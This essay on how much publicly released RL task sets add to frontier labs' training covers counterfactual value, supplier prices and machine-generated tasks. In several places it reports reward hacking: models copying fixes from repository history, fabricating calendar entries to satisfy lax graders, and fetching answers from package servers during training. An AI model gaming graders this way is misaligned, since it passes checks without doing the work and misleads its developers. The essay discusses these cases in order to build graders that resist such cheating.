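# What publicly released task sets add to the training of well-resourced AI labs

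## The question and how to measure the answer

Labs that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them partly on tasks that a program can score. The model attempts a task, the program scores the attempt, and the lab adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most of these tasks stay private. Labs buy them from contractors, write them in-house or generate them with other models. Universities, charities and start-ups also publish similar tasks, some as benchmarks for comparing models and some as training material, and any lab can download them. People who follow the field disagree about how much these public releases add to what the labs already have.

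One camp thinks public task sets add almost nothing to training, at least at a well-resourced lab, meaning one that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more on training data and far more on computing. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 startups that sell training exercises, and reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a single model on 24,667 coding exercises from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On this view, a few hundred more from a university group would make little difference. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes an economic argument that also supports this view. It argues that labs improve their exercises all the time, so the usual pace of AI progress already includes the improvement, and that the extra effort a lab puts into exercises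 comes out of other work that was probably not much less useful. Redwood was arguing against a different claim, that better exercises would soon push progress above its trend, but the reasoning applies just as well to exercises that outsiders give away.

The other camp holds that good exercises are scarce. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and at the start-ups that supply them, and concluded in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI that making good exercises had become a "key bottleneck". Dwarkesh Patel, introducing the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, wrote that data from human experts underlies most of today's AI progress. If so, a good public set should speed up whoever trains on it. The start-up Prime Intellect opened a public library of exercises for this reason, so that freely available models would not fall further behind the closed ones (*Environments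 Hub*, 2025). But when Guthmann (2026), in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, asked a forum whether publishing benchmarks does more good than harm, one commenter answered that faster AI development was the biggest drawback "by far".

Some of the people who say tasks are scarce also sell them. Scarcity also changes quickly. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* judged that a shortage of useful tasks was holding training back, and expected the labs to fix this soon. The larger problem is that the two camps are partly answering different questions. A lab might depend heavily on the tasks it already has and still gain little from another thousand. Outsiders need to know the value of the additional thousand, which first requires defining that value.

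This question matters most to groups that publish task sets to steer what models become good at. They include builders of epistemic datasets, which are meant to improve or measure skills such as forecasting, assessing arguments and telling the truth.

### Tasks, environments and graders

Suppose a calendar program gives the wrong date whenever a month begins on a Sunday. Its source files are in a repository, a folder that also stores every earlier version of them. The programmers keep tests alongside the files, which run the program on known inputs and check its output, and one of these tests now fails.

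A lab can make a task out of this. A task consists of a prompt that sets a goal ("repair the fault in the date calculation") and a grader that scores the attempt. Here the grader runs the tests after the model finishes and awards 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The environment is whatever the model works in and with, in this case a copy of the repository, an operating system, and tools for reading and editing files and running the program. The model reads some of the files, changes some lines, may run the tests itself, and stops.

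Each task has to be checked before a model attempts it, because it might be impossible or need no work. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that does this for code that humans have already repaired. The pipeline runs the tests on the faulty version, where at least one must fail. It then applies the human repair and runs the tests again. Every test that failed before must now pass, and every test that passed before must still pass.

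Other subjects need different graders. For a mathematics problem, the grader may just compare the model's answer with a reference answer. For a written report, it may be a second model that scores the text against a list of criteria. All these graders can give a high score when the model has not done the work. In the calendar case, a careless builder might leave the repository's later versions in the folder, and the model could copy the repair from them. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, as the most important mark of quality. The size of a collection is therefore a poor guide to how much a lab can learn from it.

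A task set is any collection of tasks, whether its makers publish it as a benchmark, a training dataset or a group of environments. Counting environments can also mislead, because one imitation of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one. A synthetic task is one that a program or a model has written all or most of, for instance by planting a bug in working code.

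### Three uses of a task set

Labs mostly want tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. In RL, the model attempts each task many times (64 for DeepSeek's R1). The training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average and adjusts the model towards the attempts that did better. If every attempt gets the same score, there is nothing to compare, so the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, must be above 0% and below 100%.

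A lab can also keep a step-by-step record of a successful attempt and train the model to reproduce it, much as it would train on any other text. This supervised training needs only one good record and less machinery than RL. A founder in the same interviews said that trailing developers, those with weaker models or smaller data budgets than the leading labs, tend to prefer it for that reason. According to Kourabi and Patel, the leading labs do it too, feeding records from old runs back into earlier stages of training.

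The remaining use is measurement, in which the lab runs the model on the tasks and records the score without adjusting the model. The tasks must be held out, meaning kept out of training, because a model already trained on the questions or answers will score higher than its ability warrants. This problem, called contamination, means that a lab cannot use the same public tasks both to teach a skill and to test whether the model has learned it. Measurement affects models indirectly, by helping staff decide which version to keep and which weakness to work on next. The worries about benchmarks in Guthmann's thread were largely about indirect effects, namely that benchmarks give labs better measuring tools, a target to race towards and something to show investors.

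### Counterfactual training value

A lab that trains on a new task set will usually see its model improve. That says little about the value of the set, because the lab would have trained on something else without it. Counterfactual training value is the improvement over that alternative:

$$V = p \times (G_{\text{set}} - G_{\text{displaced}})$$

Here *p* is the chance that the lab uses the set, *G*<sub>set</sub> is the gain in the model's ability from training on it, and *G*<sub>displaced</sub> is the gain the lab would have had from whatever the set replaces.

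Something is nearly always pushed out, because computing is limited. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the budget of an RL run as

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

where *B<sub>p</sub>* is the number of problems in each round of training, *n* the number of attempts at each problem and *M* the number of rounds. With *C* fixed, attempts at new problems have to come out of attempts at old ones. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) treats the sharing-out as a problem in its own right. Each task has a utility that depends on how many attempts it receives, the total number of attempts has a ceiling, and the tasks with higher utility get more of them. Under such a scheme a newcomer deserves an attempt only while that attempt would teach the model more than another go at some task already in the pool.

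Training on free tasks can still be expensive. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that an attempt at a demanding task would soon use 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), that the computing behind a million tokens could otherwise earn $15, and that the model makes 64 attempts. That comes to $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 if the lab uses the task in five runs. Their company sells expensive tasks, and they were arguing that cheap ones waste computing. Redwood Research put the figure for a hard software task between $10 and $1,000. On the $480 estimate, a lab that downloads 1,000 tasks for free still spends $480,000 of computing to train on them once.

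How much a lab gives up by doing so depends on how many good tasks it already has. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models on fixed collections of problems and found that extra computing was best used for more attempts per problem, but only up to a point. In one series they tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem, and 512 worked better. A given model can learn only so much from a given collection. A lab with more computing than its good tasks can use is therefore running some attempts from which the model learns almost nothing, and it can replace those with attempts at new tasks at little loss. The two camps disagree mainly about the size of this loss. Those who think a public release changes nothing believe that *G*<sub>displaced</sub> is nearly as large as *G*<sub>set</sub>, and those who think tasks are scarce believe it is much smaller.

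Part of that disagreement is about transfer, which is improvement on kinds of task the model never trained on. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* summarises Patel's view as being that a model learns a skill only if it has plenty of checkable examples of that skill. If so, no number of code-repair tasks can make up for missing accountancy tasks, and the first good accountancy set would replace nothing of comparable use. The commentary rejects this view even for current models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) partly supports Patel, describing transfer from RL to other work as still fairly limited.

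Training on a new set can make a model worse at an unrelated skill, so a lab has to measure the gains across every skill it cares about. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that, when models learned from mixtures of mathematics and general chat, raising the share of mathematics raised the mathematics scores every time, but the models trained on a mixture consistently did worse than the best specialists in each domain. The value of a set also depends on the developer, and one that helps a trailing developer a good deal might do nothing for the leader. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, describes findings that easier examples help most when computing power is limited, while harder or more varied ones help more on larger computing budgets.

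An example with invented numbers shows how far apart usefulness and counterfactual value can be. A group publishes 1,000 code-repair tasks. Training on them would raise a certain lab's score on its held-out coding tasks by 2.0 percentage points. The lab's own next 1,000 tasks, with the same computing, would raise it by 1.9. There is a 30% chance that the lab uses the public set. Then

$$V = 0.3 \times (2.0 - 1.9) = 0.03 \text{ points}$$

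The tasks are good, even slightly better than the lab's own, but they add only 0.03 points. If the lab were short of coding tasks and the best alternative use of the compute would add only 0.5 points, the same set would be worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 points, fifteen times as much.

In practice, *p* and the difference in gains are not independent. A lab that first tests new material on a small scale will tend to adopt a set only if it beats the alternative. A lab that skips this test may adopt a set with faulty graders and get a negative value from it.

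### The same value in days

Percentage points on one lab's private test mean little to anyone else. A more useful measure is how many days sooner the set makes a capability arrive, which is *V* divided by the lab's ordinary rate of progress. If the invented lab gains 0.1 points a day, the public set brings its coding ability forward by 0.3 days, or about seven hours. Comparing the set with nothing would have given 20 days. Redwood Research uses similar units, estimating that even a fourfold gain in the effectiveness of a lab's computing amounts to only about half a year of progress.

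Counting in days also limits the answer. If a lab could build an equivalent set in 40 days and would have started on the day of the release, the release saves it at most 40 days. If nobody at the lab had thought of building one, the saving also includes the time until somebody would have.

The days measure the difference between a history with the release and one without it, and we can observe only one of the two. Rapid progress after a release is therefore weak evidence that the release caused it. Forethought makes a similar point about shortages, arguing that a lack of good internet text slowed AI in 2025 compared with a world that had more of it, but that the overall pace did not fall because labs had found other methods such as RL.

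The size of *V* depends first on how easily a lab could replace the set itself. This is determined by the replacement cost, which is the money and time needed to produce an equivalent set, and by whether machines can generate the tasks. *V* also depends on how much a strong model can still learn from the tasks, and on whether they add variety to what the lab has or only volume. Finally, it depends on novelty, meaning whether the set shows labs a kind of task they had not thought to build, and on expertise, meaning whether the grading relies on human judgement that is hard to hire.

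## What labs buy and build, and what it costs

A lab that wants tasks it cannot download has to pay people to write them. The fullest public account of this trade is an early 2026 article by Barber and Denain. They spoke with nine people, received written answers from nine others, and asked four more to check their findings. The article quotes everyone anonymously. A researcher at a younger AI developer, speaking as a buyer, gave the same price range as the sellers.

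### From request to delivery

*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a long article on data suppliers from the Chinese technology publication 硅星人, gives an example of the office tasks that labs now buy. A manager leaves an assistant a one-line message: "I want to go to Shanghai next week to see someone, please arrange it." Before booking anything, the assistant has to search messages, emails and a calendar to find out who the manager wants to see and when they are both free.

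The lab first chooses what work it wants its model to learn. According to 硅星人, Anthropic and OpenAI start with the most economically valuable fields, and have moved through finance, law, cybersecurity and science. The lab may also specify the technical format. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its suppliers to build on particular software frameworks in most domains, because it buys from more than a dozen firms and would otherwise struggle to manage them.

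Engineers then build the environment. For the Shanghai trip, they need a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system, all filled with the correspondence of an imaginary company. When the model sends an email, the other systems must update to reflect it. The environment must reset to its starting state after each attempt, and simultaneous attempts must keep their data separate. Many suppliers still deliver simpler environments in which a person has marked out every step in advance, so a model that takes a different route may get no sensible response. To make the contents realistic, some suppliers buy the internal records of bankrupt companies. One supplier, Humanlaya, looks for firms that had about 100 employees at their peak.

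Specialists write the tasks for their own fields, so lawyers write legal tasks and doctors write medical ones, usually on contracts of at least three months. They describe the goal, write a good solution and decide how to score an attempt. A program can check some things, such as whether the amount on an invoice matches the amount in the accounts. Other tasks, such as sending an email, need several checks, because the model may send it to the wrong person or leave out the attachment. The specialist writes a rubric for these tasks, which is a list of separate criteria. 硅星人 reports that some rubrics have 40 or 50 criteria and a few have more than 100.

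Another specialist may then attempt the task without seeing the solution, which the industry calls a blind solve. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task a model fails on every attempt could be very hard or impossible, and a person's success shows that it is possible.

The builders also have to find out how a model could cheat. Suppose the grader for the Shanghai trip only checks for a meeting in the calendar. A model could score full marks by inventing a time without contacting the other person. The builders run models on the task, read the attempts that scored well, fix the grader and repeat. A founder said this takes "many many iterations". The same runs show how hard the task is. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128.

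硅星人 reports that suppliers find the people and the tasks, while the labs do the final quality control themselves after delivery. It also reports that developers have become stricter buyers, who now calculate the return on the data they buy, test it by ablation, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess.

In an ablation, the lab trains one copy of a model with the new data and another without it, then compares them. If the second copy is trained on other tasks with the same amount of computing, the comparison measures *G*<sub>set</sub> − *G*<sub>displaced</sub>, the difference in gains that determines counterfactual training value. Outsiders have to guess this difference, and even suppliers often do not know how a customer used their tasks, according to Barber and Denain.

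### Who does the work

The largest suppliers, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, began by recruiting people to label data or by matching them with jobs. Their main advantage, one founder told Barber and Denain, is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network.

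The firms that specialise in environments are much smaller. Kourabi and Patel found that almost all of them had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some copy websites, while others, such as Mechanize, concentrate on software engineering. Environment firms have started to merge with firms that supply experts. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had recreated hundreds of business applications. Mercor's experts write the tasks and the graders, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the model attempts them (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Foody justified the purchase by arguing that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves", though he had an interest in saying so, having just bought an environment company.

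Labs do a growing share of the work in-house, which avoids the supplier's margin and keeps their plans confidential. In some fields, above all AI research, their own staff are also the experts. OpenAI has a private platform for its contractors, Feather, and is building its own human data team. Confidentiality is a serious concern. Scale AI was once among the labs' largest contractors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of it, several labs largely stopped using it because they did not want Meta to see which data they were asking for. Meta suspended its own work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*).

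A developer with a popular product can also get tasks from its users' behaviour. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn that behaviour into training material, and Google could do the same with Docs and Sheets. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics, more than any technical obstacle, has kept Google from doing so.

Labs also work with the companies whose software they want their models to use. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain did not know the terms but thought the software companies probably often help build environments or tasks. Other companies refuse to cooperate. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. To train on an unwilling company's software, a lab has to build an imitation. Google has made that harder by limiting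 how fast outsiders can scrape products such as Gmail.

### Prices

Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews. Kourabi and Patel reported the website price. Erdil and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, estimated the computing figure, which covers five training runs.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 for complex software engineering |
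| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
| Contract with one supplier | $300,000 to $500,000 in one researcher's experience, and often over $1 million per quarter in one founder's |
| Computing to train on one task | About $2,400 |

OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which at $20,000 each comes to several million dollars. It can reuse them for later models without paying again.

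The price of a task mostly reflects the cost of skilled labour. Suppliers start their quotes from what an expert would normally earn for similar work and how long the task will take, according to 硅星人. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to 茄子's summary of financial documents seen by the news site The Information. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A lab that replaced Mercor with its own team would therefore save at most a third of the bill, and would have to spend some of that on recruiters and managers.

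Exclusive rights cost more partly because the supplier gives up other sales. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that some sets go to a single lab, which helps design them, while others go to several customers, who split the cost of the experts' time, the software and the checking. A supplier that could sell the same tasks to four or five labs would want four or five times as much to sell them to only one. Labs may also pay extra to keep good tasks from their competitors, but the price alone does not show how much of the premium is for that.

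The computing needed to train on a task often costs more than the task itself. Under the five-run estimate, it costs 12 times as much as a $200 task and 1.2 times as much as a $2,000 task.

### How much labs spend

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic's actual spending may have been quite different.

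Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Half of the $1 billion plan would be about 6% of that. The computing figure presumably includes the cost of serving customers, so tasks would be a larger share of the cost of training alone. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at $19 billion, which also suggests that tasks are a large expense but a much smaller one than computing.

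The figures for suppliers are firmer. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, from July 2026, reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or some $560 million, came from companies that develop large general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among Mercor's biggest customers.

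*AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) gives a larger figure, the company's own claim of $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, and Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates $3 billion for the end of October. Both figures project the current pace over a full year, so they show how fast Mercor is growing but not what its customers have paid so far. Mercor's revenue also includes work other than building tasks, such as having experts evaluate a model's answers, so it overstates what labs spend on tasks from Mercor.

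Investors expect the growth to continue. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. It also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### The cost of replacing 1,000 public tasks

These prices give a rough replacement cost for a public task set:

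$$R = N \times c + E$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *c* is the price of one task and *E* is the cost of any environments the lab has to build for them. If *E* is zero, *R* for 1,000 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each is $0.2 million to $2 million, or 0.02% to 0.2% of $1 billion. A lab that spent $1 billion on tasks alone could buy 500,000 to 5 million of them at these prices.

Leaving out *E* is reasonable for code-repair tasks, because preparing a copy of a repository is fairly cheap. For office tasks, *E* would be $100,000 if the 1,000 tasks used five copied websites, and $900,000 if they used close copies of three complex products. The larger figure would raise the upper estimate to $2.9 million, still only 0.29% of $1 billion. Software tasks rarely cost $20,000 each, but a set of 1,000 that did would cost $20 million, or 2% of $1 billion. Very few public sets are likely to be that expensive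 to replace, though sets of expert judgements, such as rated arguments, need a separate estimate.

A lab would pay more for exclusive tasks. The interviewees did not specify whether the $200 to $2,000 range is for non-exclusive sales, but if it is, 1,000 exclusive tasks would cost between $0.8 million and $10 million. The non-exclusive price is the fairer comparison for a public set, because every competitor can use the set too.

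Training on the 1,000 tasks would cost another $2.4 million in computing, so getting them for free would save the lab 8% to 45% of the combined cost of acquiring and using them.

All this assumes that the tasks work. People had already checked SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public benchmark of code-repair tasks, by hand. But 硅星人 reports that OpenAI has stopped using it and that a check of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%. Those 138 may not be typical of the benchmark, let alone of public sets in general. Still, if only 400 of 1,000 public tasks were sound, replacing those 400 would cost $80,000 to $800,000, and a lab that downloaded the set would first have to identify them.

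### Are good tasks scarce?

If a lab can order more tasks of the same kind whenever it likes, a public set in a familiar field saves it only a little money and some waiting. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds at $131 billion, so $2 million is hardly an obstacle. Dozens of suppliers compete for these orders. Anthropic is often a new supplier's first customer, and Kourabi and Patel think it wants a crowded market in which tasks become a commodity and prices fall.

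The same spending can also support the opposite conclusion, because labs would hardly pay up to $2,000 for a single task, nor would Mercor's revenue grow this fast, if good tasks were easy to get. Mercor estimates that only 2% to 5% of the data the leading labs need exists so far. Mercor sells such data and so benefits from a low estimate, but the labs' purchases suggest that they are far from having enough.

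High prices are weak evidence of scarcity, though. If a task costs $1,000, about two-thirds of that goes to contractors, and they earn, say, $100 an hour, the price covers less than seven hours of their work. Labs could buy ten times as many tasks at the same price if enough experts were willing to work at that rate. Rapid growth in revenue shows that labs want more tasks and that suppliers have managed to produce more.

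Rising prices for tasks of the same quality, or orders that suppliers could not fill, would be better evidence of scarcity. The interviews give prices at only one point in time, but they provide some evidence on unfilled orders. One founder said that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality.

The interviewees mostly blamed the difficulty of managing experts and checking their work. A founder said that finding experts was fairly easy compared with doing either. On the buyer's side, a researcher at one of the younger developers said that it is hard to find people who can oversee such a project, that contractors need motivating as well as paying, and that somebody has to make sure they are not letting a language model do the job. 硅星人 reports rumours of suppliers who have experts put their names to machine-written data. A researcher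 at a lab complained that many environments were useless because suppliers let AI throw together buggy copies of websites.

Mahapatra told 硅星人 that building a network of experts has become hard, because labs no longer want just a good Python programmer. They want someone who has, for example, connected different tools inside a customer-management system. The founder's claim that experts are easy to find may also be right, if the founder was thinking of established fields and Mahapatra of newer ones.

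If labs are short of good supervisors, the calculation above understates what a lab would give up to replace a public set. A lab can easily find $2 million, but the people who would oversee the new tasks are probably busy with other tasks the lab also wants, and moving them would set that work back. This is the best argument that a public set could matter to a rich lab.

A lab that downloads tasks still has to check that they are solvable, that the graders are hard to cheat and that the difficulty is right. If it has to do all this from scratch, the public set mainly saves it the work of writing the tasks, which the interviewees considered the easier part. The set saves more work if its makers did the checking and can show it, for instance by publishing the results of blind solves and a list of the ways models cheated before the graders were fixed. The lab could then inspect a sample instead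 of checking every task.

Some outside groups may be unusually good at building tasks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best task builders are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". A lab can try to hire such people, but it cannot quickly produce more of them by spending money.

On balance, the evidence favours the first conclusion for ordinary coding and office tasks, which many firms sell and labs already own in large numbers. The case for scarcity is stronger for carefully checked tasks in fields that few suppliers cover. Both judgements rest on a small number of anonymous interviews from early 2026, and Barber and Denain expected the market to change considerably within a year. One reason it might change is that models can now write many of the tasks. This makes tasks cheaper to write, but it eases the shortage of good ones only if machines can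 also do much of the checking.

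## What labs generate by machine

Puzzles are the easiest tasks to produce without human authors, because the program that makes a puzzle can also work out the answer. A generator of route problems, for example, could draw a random map, find the shortest route with a standard algorithm and ask the model for that route. Adding towns makes the problem harder. The supply is endless, and the grader is always right unless its code has a bug. Reasoning Gym is a public collection of such generators, and NVIDIA trained a model on it directly, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

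Labs get more varied tasks by having a language model write the material and leaving the marking to a program. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, had a large model write short functions, which they turned into four kinds of task:

- Induction: write the function, given examples of its inputs and outputs.
- Deduction: predict the output, given the function and an input.
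- Abduction: find an input that produces a given output.
- Fuzzing: find an input that makes a test of the function fail.

In every case the grader runs the code. The large model also adjusts the difficulty. It drafts a problem, a weaker solver attempts it several times (usually 32), and the large model uses the results to write an easier or harder version. In one example, it started from a contest solution about dice and wrote a problem about counting the ways dice with faces from 2 to 6 can add up to a given total. The solver succeeded in seven of eight attempts. The large model then capped the number of dice, and the pass rate fell to 25%. Revising in rounds produced about four times as many usable problems as drafting the same number independently.

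### Tasks from existing code and documents

Code that people have already repaired is another large source. For *SWE-Universe* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the Chinese company Alibaba, started with 33.3 million pull requests, or proposed changes to GitHub projects. They dropped very large changes and changes without tests, and prioritized those with a written report of the fault. That left about 1 million.

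A model then got each project running and wrote a script to grade repairs. The script had to fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. If it didn't, the model tried again, which raised the success rate on a trial group from 82.6% to 94%.

A script can meet this condition by cheating, for example by searching the source files for the repaired line. Such a script would reject a correct repair that was written differently. The team therefore had a model inspect every script and throw out those that never ran the code. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that told the two versions apart in 85% of cases, and did so without cheating in 78%.

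The finished collection has 807,693 tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so buying that many from human authors would cost about $160 million to $1.6 billion.

Some of the tasks are still bad. Chen and colleagues found vague instructions, environments that did not match the instructions, and tests that checked for things that were not in the instructions. They built another model to find such faults, and it was right about 79% of the time on a set that people had labelled.

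Documents can also supply tasks. In *KARL* (2026), a model searches a collection of documents and writes questions that the documents answer. The errors included factual mistakes that the model made while writing, which no test suite would expose.

### One task from start to finish

An office task needs software as well as a question, so DeepSeek had a model build both. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the example of a request for a three-day itinerary starting from Hangzhou, with no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction repeated. The rules for the second day are looser if the hotel is cheaper. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need at least 4 stars, and the afternoon attraction must cost less than 120 yuan.

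The process behind such a task has five steps:

1. The model receives a category, in this case travel planning. It finds or makes up data on cities, hotels, restaurants and attractions and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools for querying the database, such as one that lists every hotel in a city.
3. It writes a simple version of the task, a program that solves it and a grader. The solution may use the tools but may not read the database directly. If the grader rejects the solution, the model rewrites one or the other until they agree.
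4. It makes the task harder, updating the solution and the grader each time and adding tools where necessary.
5. DeepSeek's model attempts the finished task 100 times, and DeepSeek discards the task if every attempt fails.

DeepSeek kept 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. A model can write tasks that it usually fails because, for example, checking an itinerary against the rules is much easier than finding one that satisfies them all. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that had generated them succeeded in 12% of single attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 62%.

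These checks can miss a grader that is too lenient. Suppose the model wrote a grader that doesn't check whether each restaurant is in the right city. The model's own solution would still pass, and so would some of the 100 attempts. Catching this error requires comparing the grader with the request, a job DeepSeek later gave to another model. In the coding pipeline of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several models attempt each task, and an inspecting model then looks for factual errors, mismatches between the request and the grader, and ways to cheat. A repair model fixes the faults and sends the task back for another check. DeepSeek also trained its model to write better tasks by rewarding it for difficult tasks without serious flaws. Even so, some models in training got answers from the servers that supply software packages.

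### How much labs generate

Public sets of code-repair tasks were small when this work began. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. Fourteen months later, Chen and colleagues had about 330 times as many. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese lab Zhipu, reports more than 10,000 coding environments in nine programming languages.

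| Source | Kind of task | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Search questions | 50,275 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Code repair | 24,667 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Problems to solve by running code | 5,908 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Planning and other general tasks | 4,417, in 1,827 environments |
| *GLM-5* | Software engineering | Over 10,000 environments |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | All kinds | 21 environments and 37 datasets |
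| Chen and colleagues | Code repair | 807,693 |

The rows use different units. One of NVIDIA's environments can cover a whole type of work, such as checking formal proofs, while DeepSeek's 1,827 environments average between two and three tasks each. The totals also include some human-written material. Models wrote the prompts for about 64% of DeepSeek's 85,267 tasks, and the rest came from the internet.

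To test what the 4,417 general tasks contributed, DeepSeek took a model that had not yet been through RL and trained it on these tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three public benchmarks of tool use, while a version trained with RL only on code and search did not. DeepSeek did not train a version on human-written office tasks, so the experiment does not show whether those would have worked better than the generated ones.

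*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* makes the stronger claim that generated data and environments explain "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage of training. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms, which rules out a better algorithm as the cause. More computing could still explain part of the gains, because scores kept rising as training continued.

Chen and colleagues trained a model on 500,000 successful attempts at their tasks, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3% to over 61%. RL on the tasks raised a smaller model's score from about 32% to 42% on a version of the benchmark that covers several programming languages. Both results compare a model with and without the extra training, so they don't show how much Alibaba would have gained from other tasks it could have used.

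### Real problems against synthetic ones

Sancaktar and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on either 25,000 real programming contest problems or 20,000 synthetic problems (5,000 each of induction, deduction, abduction and fuzzing). They tested programming on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and transfer to mathematics on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They measured the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in several attempts (ten for programming).

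The synthetic set did better on mathematics and on programming with ten attempts, but the study reports no clear advantage on programming with a single attempt. Results for another small model, Qwen3 8B Base, were similar. Using four kinds of task seems to matter, since training on 20,000 problems of one kind transferred less well to mathematics. The study gives training curves but no table of final scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

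Increasing the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 improved the Qwen model only a little. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the original 25,000 gave better results than the 81,000 real problems on most programming measures, though slightly worse results on medium-difficulty problems. In mathematics, adding synthetic problems helped Llama and a larger Qwen model, but Qwen3 8B did about the same or slightly worse.

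Synthetic problems helped less when a model trained only on synthetic problems of one kind. The Qwen model's overall programming score matched the score from training on real problems, but it improved mostly on easy problems and did worse on medium ones. Sancaktar and colleagues suspect that the generator produced too many easy problems.

These results may not apply to leading labs, mainly because the model that wrote the problems was much larger than the models trained on them. It had 120 billion parameters, while they had between 8 and 32 billion. A lab at the frontier has no stronger model to write its tasks. DeepSeek's experiment partly addresses this concern, because the model that generated its general tasks was closely related to the one trained on them.

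### When a program can check the answer

In such fields, machine generation makes any fixed public set less valuable. A further 1,000 code-repair tasks would enlarge Chen and colleagues' collection by 0.12%. For a lab with a similar collection, *G*<sub>set</sub> − *G*<sub>displaced</sub> would probably be close to zero.

A lab can also generate tasks that target its own model's weaknesses. DeepSeek's staff and outside partners use its latest model in their daily work and report examples of failures. The pipeline then recreates the tools and circumstances of each failure so that the model can be trained on them. People who build public task sets do not have these records. A generator can also produce harder tasks as the model improves, while the difficulty of a public set is fixed.

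But small hand-made sets can still improve a strong model. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes RL on 1,700 expert-built tasks for Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The model's pooled results on six outside benchmarks improved, and chance alone would produce a gain that large less than 0.1% of the time. The improvement also held on benchmarks released after the team collected its tasks. This is good evidence that *G*<sub>set</sub> can be well above zero for a set of that size. Learning whether experts were necessary would require repeating the training with 1,700 generated tasks.

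Generating tasks by machine also takes a lot of engineering to set up. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes running millions of isolated environments at once and the work needed to keep them from interfering with one another. A developer that is behind and has no such system would gain more from a ready-made task set than a lab that has one.

### When only a model can judge

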